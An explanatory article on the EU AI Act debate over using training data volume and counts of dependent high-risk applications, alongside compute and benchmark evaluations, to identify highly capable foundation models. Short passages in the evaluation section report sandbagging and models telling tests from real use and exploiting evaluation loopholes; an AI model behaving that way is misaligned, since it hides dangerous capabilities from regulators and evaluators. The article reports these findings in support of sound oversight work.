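# Training data volume and dependent high-risk applications as criteria for highly capable foundation models

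## The 2023 proposal and what it was meant to identify

Training data volume and the number of high-risk applications that depend on a model are two criteria for deciding which foundation models should be subject to stricter legal requirements. A foundation model is an AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 2, that a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. Spain proposed both criteria in October 2023, when it held the rotating Presidency of the Council of the European Union and was guiding the member states through negotiations on the EU AI Act. The usual criterion was, and still is, the amount of computation used in training, but the Presidency wanted something that would not become outdated as quickly.

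Legislators set such thresholds in many fields. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision than smaller ones, and US businesses with under $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group the state convened, gives both examples. A bank's assets are listed on its balance sheet, but there is no agreed way to measure how capable an AI model is, and most of the disagreement about criteria stems from this.

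### Models, data, compute and high-risk uses

A foundation model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. For a language model, the data is text, which software first splits into tokens, units that are often shorter than a word. Training data volume is the amount of data processed during training, usually measured in tokens.

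Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). This is easily confused with FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. In *Drawing Lines*, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford CRFM (2023) cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which would take that chip more than two thousand years. The same essay gives a data volume of 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2. Compute rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of data, so data volume is one of its main determinants.

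Both figures are proxies for a property that legislators care about but cannot easily measure directly.

The other criterion, dependent high-risk applications, relies on how the AI Act classifies uses. Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk because of what people use it for, such as ranking job applicants, scoring credit, or certain work in policing, migration and border control. Annex III of the Act lists the areas. A system is more than a model. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). A dependent high-risk application is a high-risk system that runs on a given foundation model. If a recruitment firm sells a tool that passes CVs to GPT-5 for ranking, that tool is one dependent high-risk application of GPT-5.

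### The Presidency's note of 17 October 2023

The proposal appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note numbered 13921/23. The Presidency wrote it for the committee of member-state ambassadors, a week before negotiators from the Council, the Parliament and the Commission were due to meet for the fourth time. The part on foundation models, in Annex II, describes possible compromises, which the Presidency called landing zones and on which it wanted early feedback. This part contains no draft legal text, so its wording should not be read as closely as a statute's.

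The sketch has three layers of duties. Providers of all foundation models would document and evaluate their models and pass information to the companies that build on them. Providers of "very capable" foundation models would have further duties. Before putting such a model on the market, or when retraining it, they would have outside experts try to make it misbehave (red-teaming) and would set up a system for assessing and reducing risks. Independent auditors would later check their compliance. The third layer would apply to general-purpose AI systems "at scale", meaning those with very many users. The Presidency suggested thresholds of 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users, both in square brackets to mark them as negotiable.

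The note defines a very capable foundation model as one whose capabilities exceed the current state of the art and which people may not yet fully understand. Whether a model meets either condition depends on when it is assessed, because a model that surpasses all earlier ones becomes the state of the art on release, and people come to understand it better over time. The Presidency did not explain when, if ever, a model would leave the category.

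Since no tools existed to predict or measure such capabilities, the Presidency used training compute instead, without specifying a number. The threshold would match the compute that observers expected the best-performing models of 2024 and 2025 to use, so that it would cover the most advanced models at about the time the Act took effect. A model that reached the threshold would be presumed highly capable. Its provider would have to notify a new AI Office, and could rebut the presumption in the notification by showing that the model was not very capable. The Office could also, exceptionally, designate a model below the threshold, notably after an investigation prompted by a warning from scientists. The Presidency acknowledged that compute was a weak proxy, because it rested on very recent calculations for language models only and because models were becoming more efficient. Later implementing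 acts were meant to provide better tools, which the Office could use to adjust the threshold.

The Presidency wrote that two more metrics could help make the criteria as "future proof" as possible. One is the amount of data used to train a model, which according to unnamed research "is not expected to alter in the coming years". The other is the model's potential impact on users, measured by the number of high-risk AI applications that run on it.

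The remark about data is ambiguous. Taken literally, it predicts that the amount of data will stay the same, which is odd because developers choose that amount and had been increasing it for years. The Presidency may instead have meant that the relationship between data and capability would stay the same, but it gave no citation that could settle the question. It also did not explain whether the new metrics would replace compute, provide a second way into the category, or only inform the Office's decisions on individual models. The note gives no threshold for either metric and no unit for data.

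The Presidency was more practical about counting applications. The planned Act would already require providers of high-risk systems to register them. Under the note's proposal, providers would also state on the form whether the system runs on a foundation model and, if so, which one. The AI Office could then add up the entries for each model using information from downstream companies, who know what they have built on, without asking the model's developer anything.

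### Capability, risk and impact

A legislator may want to single out a model for its capability, its risk or its impact. Capability is what the model can do, such as write working software, plan an experiment or persuade a reader. Risk is how likely the model is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. Impact is how much depends on the model, through the people who use it and the decisions it plays a part in.

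A model's capability and its impact on the public can differ widely. A developer may build the most capable model to date but keep it in the laboratory, where it has almost no impact on the public. A model of average ability may be built into hundreds of recruitment tools, and a single flaw in it would then affect a great many job applicants at once. Capability also differs from risk. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that a model below the frontier on general tests may still be able to help with a cyberattack and comply when asked. Heim and Koessler add that the risk from a given level of capability also depends on conditions outside the model, for instance how many people want to misuse it and how well society can absorb an attack.

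The Presidency's note justifies extra attention by risk, meaning danger to life or public health at large, or damage to democratic processes through mass disinformation, but it defines the category by capability alone. Data volume is at least relevant to capability, since developers train on more data to get a better model. The number of high-risk applications built on a model measures its impact, a word the Presidency itself used. As a test for "very capable" models, it would catch an ordinary model that became popular with makers of hiring software and miss a model of unprecedented ability that was too new for anyone to have built on it.

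Heim and Koessler expect people to use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so impact and capability should tend to rise together. This is only a partial defence, because price, licence terms and distribution also affect which model a software company picks. A better defence is that the Presidency wanted to catch important models of either kind but wrote the definition too narrowly. If so, the count of applications belongs in a separate category, just as the note already put user numbers in its layer for systems "at scale".

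The Commission's outside experts later proposed something very close to separate metrics for capability, risk and impact. Vanschoren's study recommends classifying models by general capability and by a demonstrated tendency to cause specific harms. The third part of the proposal is reach, or how widely people use a model. The companion study on reach, edited by Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025), sets out a separate trigger for it with its own reporting thresholds.

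### Four bases for singling out a model

A month after the Presidency's note, Bommasani sorted the available criteria into four groups, describing the developer, the resources used to build the model, the model's evaluation results, and its downstream impact. The groups differ in when anyone can know whether a model meets their criteria, which matters to a legislator about as much as accuracy does.

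Bommasani rejected developer size as a criterion, even though it is known at any time. OpenAI and Anthropic had few employees when they built some of the world's most influential models, while many large firms train a narrow model as a sideline and would come under strict duties for no good reason. California has since adopted a size criterion, but only in combination with a compute threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained a model above that threshold and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

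A developer can estimate the resources for training a model, chiefly compute and data, before training starts. This gives the company time to prepare and gives a regulator a chance to influence how the company trains the model. However, Bommasani found no demonstration that compute predicts the results of risk evaluations, let alone a model's effect on society, and warned against using compute alone.

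Evaluation results are available only once there is a model to test, but that still leaves time to act before release. Downstream impact becomes visible only after release, once other companies have built on the model and people have used their products. Bommasani nevertheless thought downstream impact was the right basis in principle. If models are scrutinized because of their effect on society, then regulators should look at that effect, as the EU already did for online platforms, where the strictest duties begin at 45 million monthly users. But impact was hard to measure because no one was tracking which applications relied on which models. Bommasani proposed, in almost the same words as the Presidency, requiring providers of high-risk systems to declare the foundation models they depend on when they register.

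The Presidency's two metrics become available at different stages of a model's life. Data volume is a resource measure that the developer knows early, but it provides little direct information about harm. The number of high-risk applications that depend on the model measures impact, which is closer to what the public cares about, but it is unavailable at release. The note's stricter duties begin before a model goes on the market, so a count of applications cannot trigger them in time for the first version. It could trigger them for later versions, because the note applies the same duties to retraining.

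### Google's case for testing performance

Of these measures, Google wanted only the evaluations. In October 2023 it set out its position on the emerging compromise in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*.

Google argued that if highly capable models are defined by performing much better than others across a wide range of tasks, regulators should measure performance, not inputs such as compute and data. It granted that larger models tend to be more capable, but only when the architecture, training algorithm and dataset stay the same, and developers change all of these continually. It named LLaMA and Mistral 7B as small models with surprisingly strong results. It also described two hypothetical models trained with the same compute, where one developer checks its data for bias and errors and tests for safety throughout, and the other does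 neither. The models would pose different risks despite their equal FLOP counts. Testing the finished models would reveal the difference, much as regulators crash-test cars instead of inspecting the details of their production. Google dismissed the Presidency's data and application metrics, along with the rest, as imprecise.

Others objected to compute more strongly that month. In *Regulation of Foundation Models/General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the European AI Forum and the companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic denied that FLOP counts correlate with capability, beyond showing that a model is large. This goes too far, because research on scaling laws, which Heim and Koessler review, has found a regular relation between training compute and a model's error in predicting its data, and lower error usually brings better abilities. Google's view that the relation holds but shifts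 as methods change fits the evidence better.

Google called performance tests the closest approximation of risk, but it also conceded that capability is not representative of risk or of impact on fundamental rights, since a weaker model in a sensitive setting can do more damage. Both claims can be true only if the tests measure harmful behaviour as well as skill, and such tests are harder to build. Google also admitted that the field of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) was very young. It proposed that the Act state the aim and leave the choice of tests, and therefore the choice of models in scope, to voluntary codes or similar forums. Companies like Google would then have helped write the tests used to decide whether strict duties apply to them.

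Bommasani, who helped design HELM, a well-known benchmark for foundation models, shared the hope. But he judged evaluations "promising but immature" and not yet fit to be the basis for a legal classification. Heim and Koessler gave detailed reasons the following year. Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's answers. It is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, though testers can show that it has one. A company can choose flattering tests or have its model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Heim and Koessler concluded that regulators should use compute as an inexpensive first filter and apply capability tests to the models it identifies.

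In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) work out Google's idea in detail. They propose a set of six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. As an example, they took the scores of more than 30 models on four of these benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the models. They interpret that sum as general capability.

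To score a new model, the regulator multiplies the share of tasks the model gets right on each of four benchmarks by a fixed weight, adds the results, and subtracts 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions; 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test; 2.30 for MATH-level-5, a mathematics test; and 1.98 for HumanEval, a programming test.

The regulator also chooses a reference model as the borderline case. If that model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, the threshold is 0.99, which a model would reach by answering about 61 per cent of the questions correctly on each of the four benchmarks. To save money, the regulator would stop testing weak models early, for instance those that score below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro.

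The scheme is clear and easy to apply, but it soon goes out of date. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected that by May 2025, before their study was published, HumanEval had stopped separating the leading models. They recommend renewing benchmarks, thresholds and reference models every six months. To discourage sandbagging, they rely partly on developers not wanting a low score to make their product look bad, and partly on a rule that the regulator's result prevails if the regulator gets substantially better performance from the model by the same method. They limit their claim to capability. Vanschoren found that tests of harmful behaviour were fairly mature for cybersecurity but at an early stage for manipulation and loss of control.

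Bengio and colleagues report that by February 2026 it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. This new difficulty makes the crash-test comparison fail, because a car hits the wall in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring.

The institutions that Bommasani was waiting for now exist. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a mid-2026 guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, 11 jurisdictions have public bodies that test foundation models, and in June 2026 the US president ordered a voluntary framework for government testing of frontier models. As the "gap" in the post's title implies, the tests still fall short. Google was right that a regulator should look at what a model does, and regulators can now do much more of that than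 in 2023. But they cannot safely exempt a model from scrutiny because of a good test result alone. Data volume and dependent applications therefore still have a place, because neither measure depends on how the model behaves when tested.

### Five tests for a criterion

Heim and Koessler list the features that make a metric useful to regulators, and California's working group has a shorter list. Five questions cover most of both lists.

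1. Does the metric track its target? A metric for capability should rise and fall with capability, and a metric for impact with impact, so the answer depends on naming the target first.
2. When is it known? A company cannot follow rules about how to train a model if it learns that they apply only after release.
3. Can it be measured? People need an agreed method, and someone other than the developer should be able to check the result. The working group points to earlier AI rules in New York, where regulated companies decided for themselves whether they were in scope, and warns that most may then decide they are not.
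4. Can it be manipulated? The danger is that a company lowers the number without changing what the number stands for.
5. Does it stay valid? Technology and markets move, and a threshold that picks out the right models this year may pick out the wrong ones in three.

Heim and Koessler also care whether a metric tracks a developer's costs, so that small firms escape heavy duties. That is a question of who can bear the rules, and it has no bearing on which models are very capable. Their first-pass ratings, which they call preliminary, look like this on the five questions:

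| | Training compute | Amount and quality of training data | Applications | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium | High for some risks, low for others | Medium to high |
| Known before development and deployment | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Before deployment only |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium |
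| Need for updates | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

The ratings fit the Presidency's metrics only loosely. Heim and Koessler rate the amount and quality of data together, whereas the Presidency proposed the amount alone. They use "applications" to mean what people use a model for, which a developer may know before release, rather than a running count of high-risk systems. They rate the chance of verifying training data from outside as medium to high, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that the size of a training set may be entirely unobservable because outsiders have no access to the data.

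## Training data volume as an indicator of capability

The Presidency's note gives no reason why the amount of training data should identify very capable models. The most natural argument runs as follows:

1. Training a model on more data lowers its prediction error.
2. A model with lower prediction error can do more things, and do them better.
3. Therefore a threshold for training data will pick out the most capable models.

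Both premises are broadly true when models are otherwise equal. But a legal threshold applies to models that differ in size, design, data quality and later training. The conclusion therefore follows only if these other factors matter little or rise with the amount of data.

### How data lowers prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its error, called the loss, is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. In the usual units, a loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5 per cent.

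Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured how the loss depends on the size of the model and the amount of data. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. To the results they fitted a formula, known as a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since most sentences can continue in more than one way. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text, and it shrinks as D grows. The constants A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink.

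Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart, repeated the fit, and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the printed formula even less accurate. The original constants implied that a developer with a fixed compute budget should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods.

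The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter has held up well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the original Chinchilla paper were ambiguous, with differences of up to 15.2 per cent, but they got roughly the same ratio whichever count they used.

Forecasts of the loss itself are much less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for alternative constants that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended the resulting formulas to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a similar weakness. The formula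 describes the original experiments well, but its predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the predicted ones widens. These results do not cast doubt on the claim that more data lowers the loss, but they do mean that a regulator cannot reliably forecast the loss of the largest models from the number of training tokens.

### What happens when data grows and the model stays small

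The scaling law has separate terms for size and data, so data can only remove its own share of the loss. Suppose a developer fixes a model at 0.6 billion parameters and keeps adding text. The corrected constants give these values:

| Training tokens | Loss due to model size | Loss due to limited data | Total loss, including E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 0.427 | 0.429 | 2.673 |
| 1 trillion | 0.427 | 0.085 | 2.329 |
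| 36 trillion | 0.427 | 0.023 | 2.267 |
| 360 trillion | 0.427 | 0.010 | 2.254 |

Increasing a small model's training data from 12 billion tokens to 1 trillion lowers its loss by 0.34. The next 35 trillion tokens lower it by only 0.06, and even unlimited data would not bring it below 2.244. The same formula gives a loss of 1.95 for a model with 540 billion parameters trained on only 0.78 trillion tokens, 46 times less data than the small model's 36 trillion. These numbers illustrate the shape of the scaling law and are not forecasts, because the calculation uses the constants far outside the range of the original experiments.

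The law also predicts that an infinitely large model trained on just 10 billion tokens would have a loss of about 2.28, slightly worse than the 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion. For a model trained from scratch on ordinary text, a very small amount of data is therefore good evidence against high capability, while a very large amount is much weaker evidence for it.

### From lower error to wider capability

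Hoffmann and colleagues also ran the experiment that best supports data volume as a criterion. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The team used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, it averaged 65.1 per cent against Gopher's 54.4.

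A regulator who looked only at compute would have treated the two models as equals, while one who also looked at training data volume could have identified the better model. The evidence is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), which improved results in smaller tests, and because there were only two training runs at this scale. Still, the gains are broad enough to support the claim that lower loss generally brings wider ability.

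Training data volume is an indicator of general capability, but legislators worry about particular abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker was writing about compute thresholds, but the criticism applies equally to data thresholds.

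Harmful behaviour may not track a model's loss at all. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher, but when Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 unprompted text samples from each model, an automatic classifier gave them nearly the same mean toxicity score, 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher.

### Why data and compute rank models differently

A simple approximation connects training compute with size and data:

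C ≈ 6ND

To process one token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this estimate with a detailed count for six models and found that the detailed count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the estimate.

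A token count alone gives little information about training compute, because the formula also depends on the number of parameters. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 111 billion parameters to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, because 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 15 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.11 × 10¹¹. A model with 1 billion parameters and the same data would use less than a hundredth of that compute. The token count also varies slightly with how software splits the text. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training a language model on 12.5 trillion tokens, a count that would exceed 15 trillion with the other tokenizers it compares.

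A model trained on more data can still use far less compute. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, on about 36 trillion tokens. The smallest therefore used about 6 × 0.6 × 10⁹ × 36 × 10¹² ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Google's PaLM (2022), with 540 billion parameters and 0.78 trillion training tokens, used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the same figure. The smallest Qwen3 model was thus trained on about 46 times as much data as PaLM, but with about one nineteenth of the compute.

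Two families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show the same problem. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a smaller model, Flash, and a larger one, Pro. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The table applies C ≈ 6ND to the main training phase. Several of the models are "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so N counts only the active parameters.

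| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 22 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 4.7 billion | 22 trillion | 6.2 × 10²³ |
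| K2-Horizon 32B | 32 billion | 22 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 24 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek's Pro model was trained on only 3 per cent more text than Flash but used almost four times the compute. In the K2-Horizon family, a threshold of 20 trillion tokens would include the 3.7B model, which the developers designed for local assistants on consumer hardware, but exclude their 375B flagship.

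Compute does not rank this family perfectly either. It puts the 32B model above the flagship, and it puts the 36B-A4B model far below the 32B, although the developers found that these two perform almost equally well. They trained both on the same data, so data volume ranks this pair more accurately. A better design allowed the 36B-A4B model to nearly match the 32B with a seventh of the active parameters.

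Data and compute would always rank models in the same order if every developer used 20 tokens per parameter. N would then equal D/20, so C would equal 0.3D², and 10²⁵ FLOP would correspond to about 5.8 trillion tokens. But developers have never kept to one ratio. Before 2022, many followed earlier advice to put most of any extra compute into larger models, and trained on about 300 billion tokens whatever the model's size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists eight versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Their compute differs by a factor of up to about 1,400, but a data threshold could not have distinguished between them.

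Many developers now deliberately train models on more data than is optimal for their training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but this ratio does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects many users may prefer to train a small model for far longer because it is cheaper to run. Qwen3-0.6B was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues projected that 21.2 trillion tokens would be optimal for a model with a trillion parameters, trained with 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. K2-Horizon 3.7B was trained on slightly more tokens than that with about 1/250 of the compute.

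Alibaba's results suggest that compute is a better indicator of capability than data volume when developers train a smaller model on more data. Qwen3-32B was trained on twice as many tokens as its predecessor Qwen2.5-72B but has fewer than half the parameters, so training the two took similar amounts of compute, roughly 6.9 × 10²⁴ and 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Alibaba reports that before any later training they performed comparably overall, with the newer model ahead in science, mathematics and coding. Doubling the data mostly made up for the smaller size and did not make the model much more capable overall.

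### Quality, type and diversity of data

The scaling law treats every token as equally useful, because Hoffmann and colleagues drew all the text in their main experiments from the same collection. The constants change with other text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), for example, fits the law to training runs on C4, a public collection of web pages, and finds E ≈ 1.87, A ≈ 521, B ≈ 1,488 and an exponent of 0.353 for both size and data. A single legal threshold in tokens would not account for such differences, which come from at least three properties of data that volume does not measure.

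Quality is how much a model can learn from each token. Duplicated pages, automatically generated filler and wrong answers add to the volume but teach the model little. Hooker reviews research showing that developers can remove duplicates and weak examples without hurting performance. A criterion based on volume therefore creates an awkward incentive, because a developer who discards the worst third of a data set may get an equally good or better model that falls further below the threshold. Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger data sets to help only if the quality stayed high.

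Data type is what the tokens represent, such as prose, program code, images or DNA. A threshold based only on the number of tokens does not take it into account. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The second threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because such a model could help someone design a pathogen long before it could do much else. A model as small as Qwen3-0.6B would have crossed it if trained on 36 trillion tokens of biological sequences.

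Diversity is how many subjects, languages and kinds of task the data covers. A trillion tokens of weather records and a trillion tokens of books, code and scientific papers are equal in volume, but only the second collection is likely to produce a model with general abilities. When Alibaba moved from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, it doubled the volume and increased the number of languages and dialects from 29 to 119. It also labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and other features to choose a better mixture. Because volume, quality and diversity often improve together like this, comparisons between generations of models make volume look more powerful than it is by itself.

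Even with identical data, the best amount to train on depends on the kind of model. Most language models write one token after another, whereas diffusion language models start from masked or scrambled text and refine many tokens at once. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that, for the same compute, a diffusion model should be smaller and train on 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as under the usual rule. Such a model would therefore reach a data threshold sooner, for a reason unrelated to its capability.

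### Gaining capability without much more data

Recent experiments show several ways to improve a model without adding a great deal of text, which makes training data volume a less useful indicator of capability.

The effect of better design is the easiest to isolate, because researchers can hold the data fixed. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora Super Computer* (2026) compares two models trained on the same data set of 4 trillion tokens. One was an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the other was a mixture of experts with 6.9 billion, of which it used about 1 billion for each token. The mixture of experts matched the ordinary model's final accuracy after about 500 billion tokens, an eighth of the data.

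*EMO* (2026) gives a similar result. Its baseline model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, consistently beat OLMoE, an earlier model trained on 5 trillion tokens of the same data. The developers attribute this to changes such as adding a component that every token passes through. Size may explain part of the gain, since the baseline has 14 billion parameters in total and OLMoE about 7 billion, though both use only about 1 billion at a time.

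More careful selection of data can have effects of similar size, but companies rarely test those effects separately. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that performs as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro before later training, while activating 8 or 16 billion parameters instead of 49 billion. DeepSeek credits this partly to better data selection and a more diverse dataset that is not limited to text. The company also changed the model's design, so outsiders cannot tell how much the data contributed.

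Synthetic data, which other AI models generate, also makes training data volume a weaker indicator of capability. A developer can now increase the token count by running a model for longer, without collecting new text. Alibaba used specialised models to produce trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code for Qwen3, and the K2-Horizon developers produced about 10 trillion. Synthetic tokens may be more or less useful than ordinary web pages, depending on the model that wrote them and how well the developer filters them.

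Distillation goes further by training a small model to imitate a stronger one. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) measured what this can achieve. They used tests whose questions are rated by how much they demand of a given ability. A model's score for each ability was the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. They then averaged each model's scores across abilities such as comprehension, abstraction and logical reasoning.

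Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored 3.73. DeepSeek had distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which gave them abilities that DeepSeek had already paid to develop. Scores rose with size among these distilled models, from 2.85 with 1.5 billion parameters to 3.68 with 7 billion, 4.13 with 14 billion and 4.40 with 32 billion. The 7-billion version almost matched Llama 3.1, a model 58 times its size. A regulator looking at size or the volume of original training data would not have expected the 14-billion version to beat Llama 3.1.

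In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Most of the training material is the model's own attempts, so a count of collected data hardly includes it. The K2-Horizon developers trained five specialised versions of their flagship this way, for fields such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning, and merged them into one model. They then added about 330 billion tokens of demonstrations, equal to roughly 2 per cent of the text in the main training phase.

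Burden and colleagues' scores hint at how much reinforcement learning can add to a model's capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 3.90, and o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored 5.33. OpenAI has not disclosed either model's training data, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning. For small models, Alibaba found that distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning and took less effort.

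These methods also make compute thresholds less reliable. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, concludes that the link between compute in the main training phase and capability has weakened. It attributes this to synthetic data, training in which models play against themselves, and longer reasoning at the time of use. The study still considers compute the best proxy available before release. These changes weaken data volume as an indicator more than they weaken compute. Generating practice attempts and learning from them may require almost no new text, but it takes many operations, which a regulator can choose to include in a compute total.

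### Google's objection and the best case for data volume

In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google gave two reasons for dismissing training data volume as a metric. First, models trained on less data can also carry risk. Second, someone can later fine-tune (train a little further) a model built on a large dataset for riskier uses, which would make the original data figure even less informative.

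Google's point about smaller training sets has held up. Results for distilled models and better designs show that models can be highly capable with little data or few parameters. This evidence extends the point from risk, which Google was discussing, to capability, which the Presidency used to define its category. Without it, one could have replied at the time that Google was addressing a different question.

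The point about fine-tuning is weaker, because if people can easily adapt a broadly trained model to dangerous purposes, regulators have a reason to pay attention to it. However, a token count from the original training run does not reflect changes made by later fine-tuning.

Google's objection rules out relying on data volume alone, but data volume can still supplement other evidence. It can distinguish between models trained with equal compute, as with Chinchilla and Gopher. In a more recent pair, PaLM and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Flash was trained on 41 times as much text and also benefited from four more years of research. A high token count can also alert a regulator to a small model trained for an unusually long time. Such a model is cheap to run and may spread widely, but it would look unimportant if judged by compute alone. Hooker recommends replacing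 single compute thresholds with an index of several measures, which could include data volume, preferably alongside information about the type and source of the data.

Training data volume also helps regulators check the compute that companies report. The Joint Research Centre study recommends that developers estimate their compute in two ways, from the hardware they used and from the model's size and data, so that a regulator can compare the results. Suppose a company declares 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the declared amount, so the regulator would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

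## Counting training data consistently

A regulator can check declared compute against a token count only if the company counts tokens the way the regulator expects. The Presidency left both the unit and the counting rule open. Totals for the same model can differ more than fivefold under different reasonable rules.

### Collected, kept and read

Developers collect much more text than they use to train their models. Microsoft crawled and parsed about 1.2 trillion web pages for its language model MAI-Thinking-1, according to its technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). Filters for adult content, piracy and other unwanted material cut the collection to 794 billion pages, and Microsoft also removed sites with a lot of AI-generated text. A regulator who counted everything Microsoft collected would include about 400 billion pages that were not used for training.

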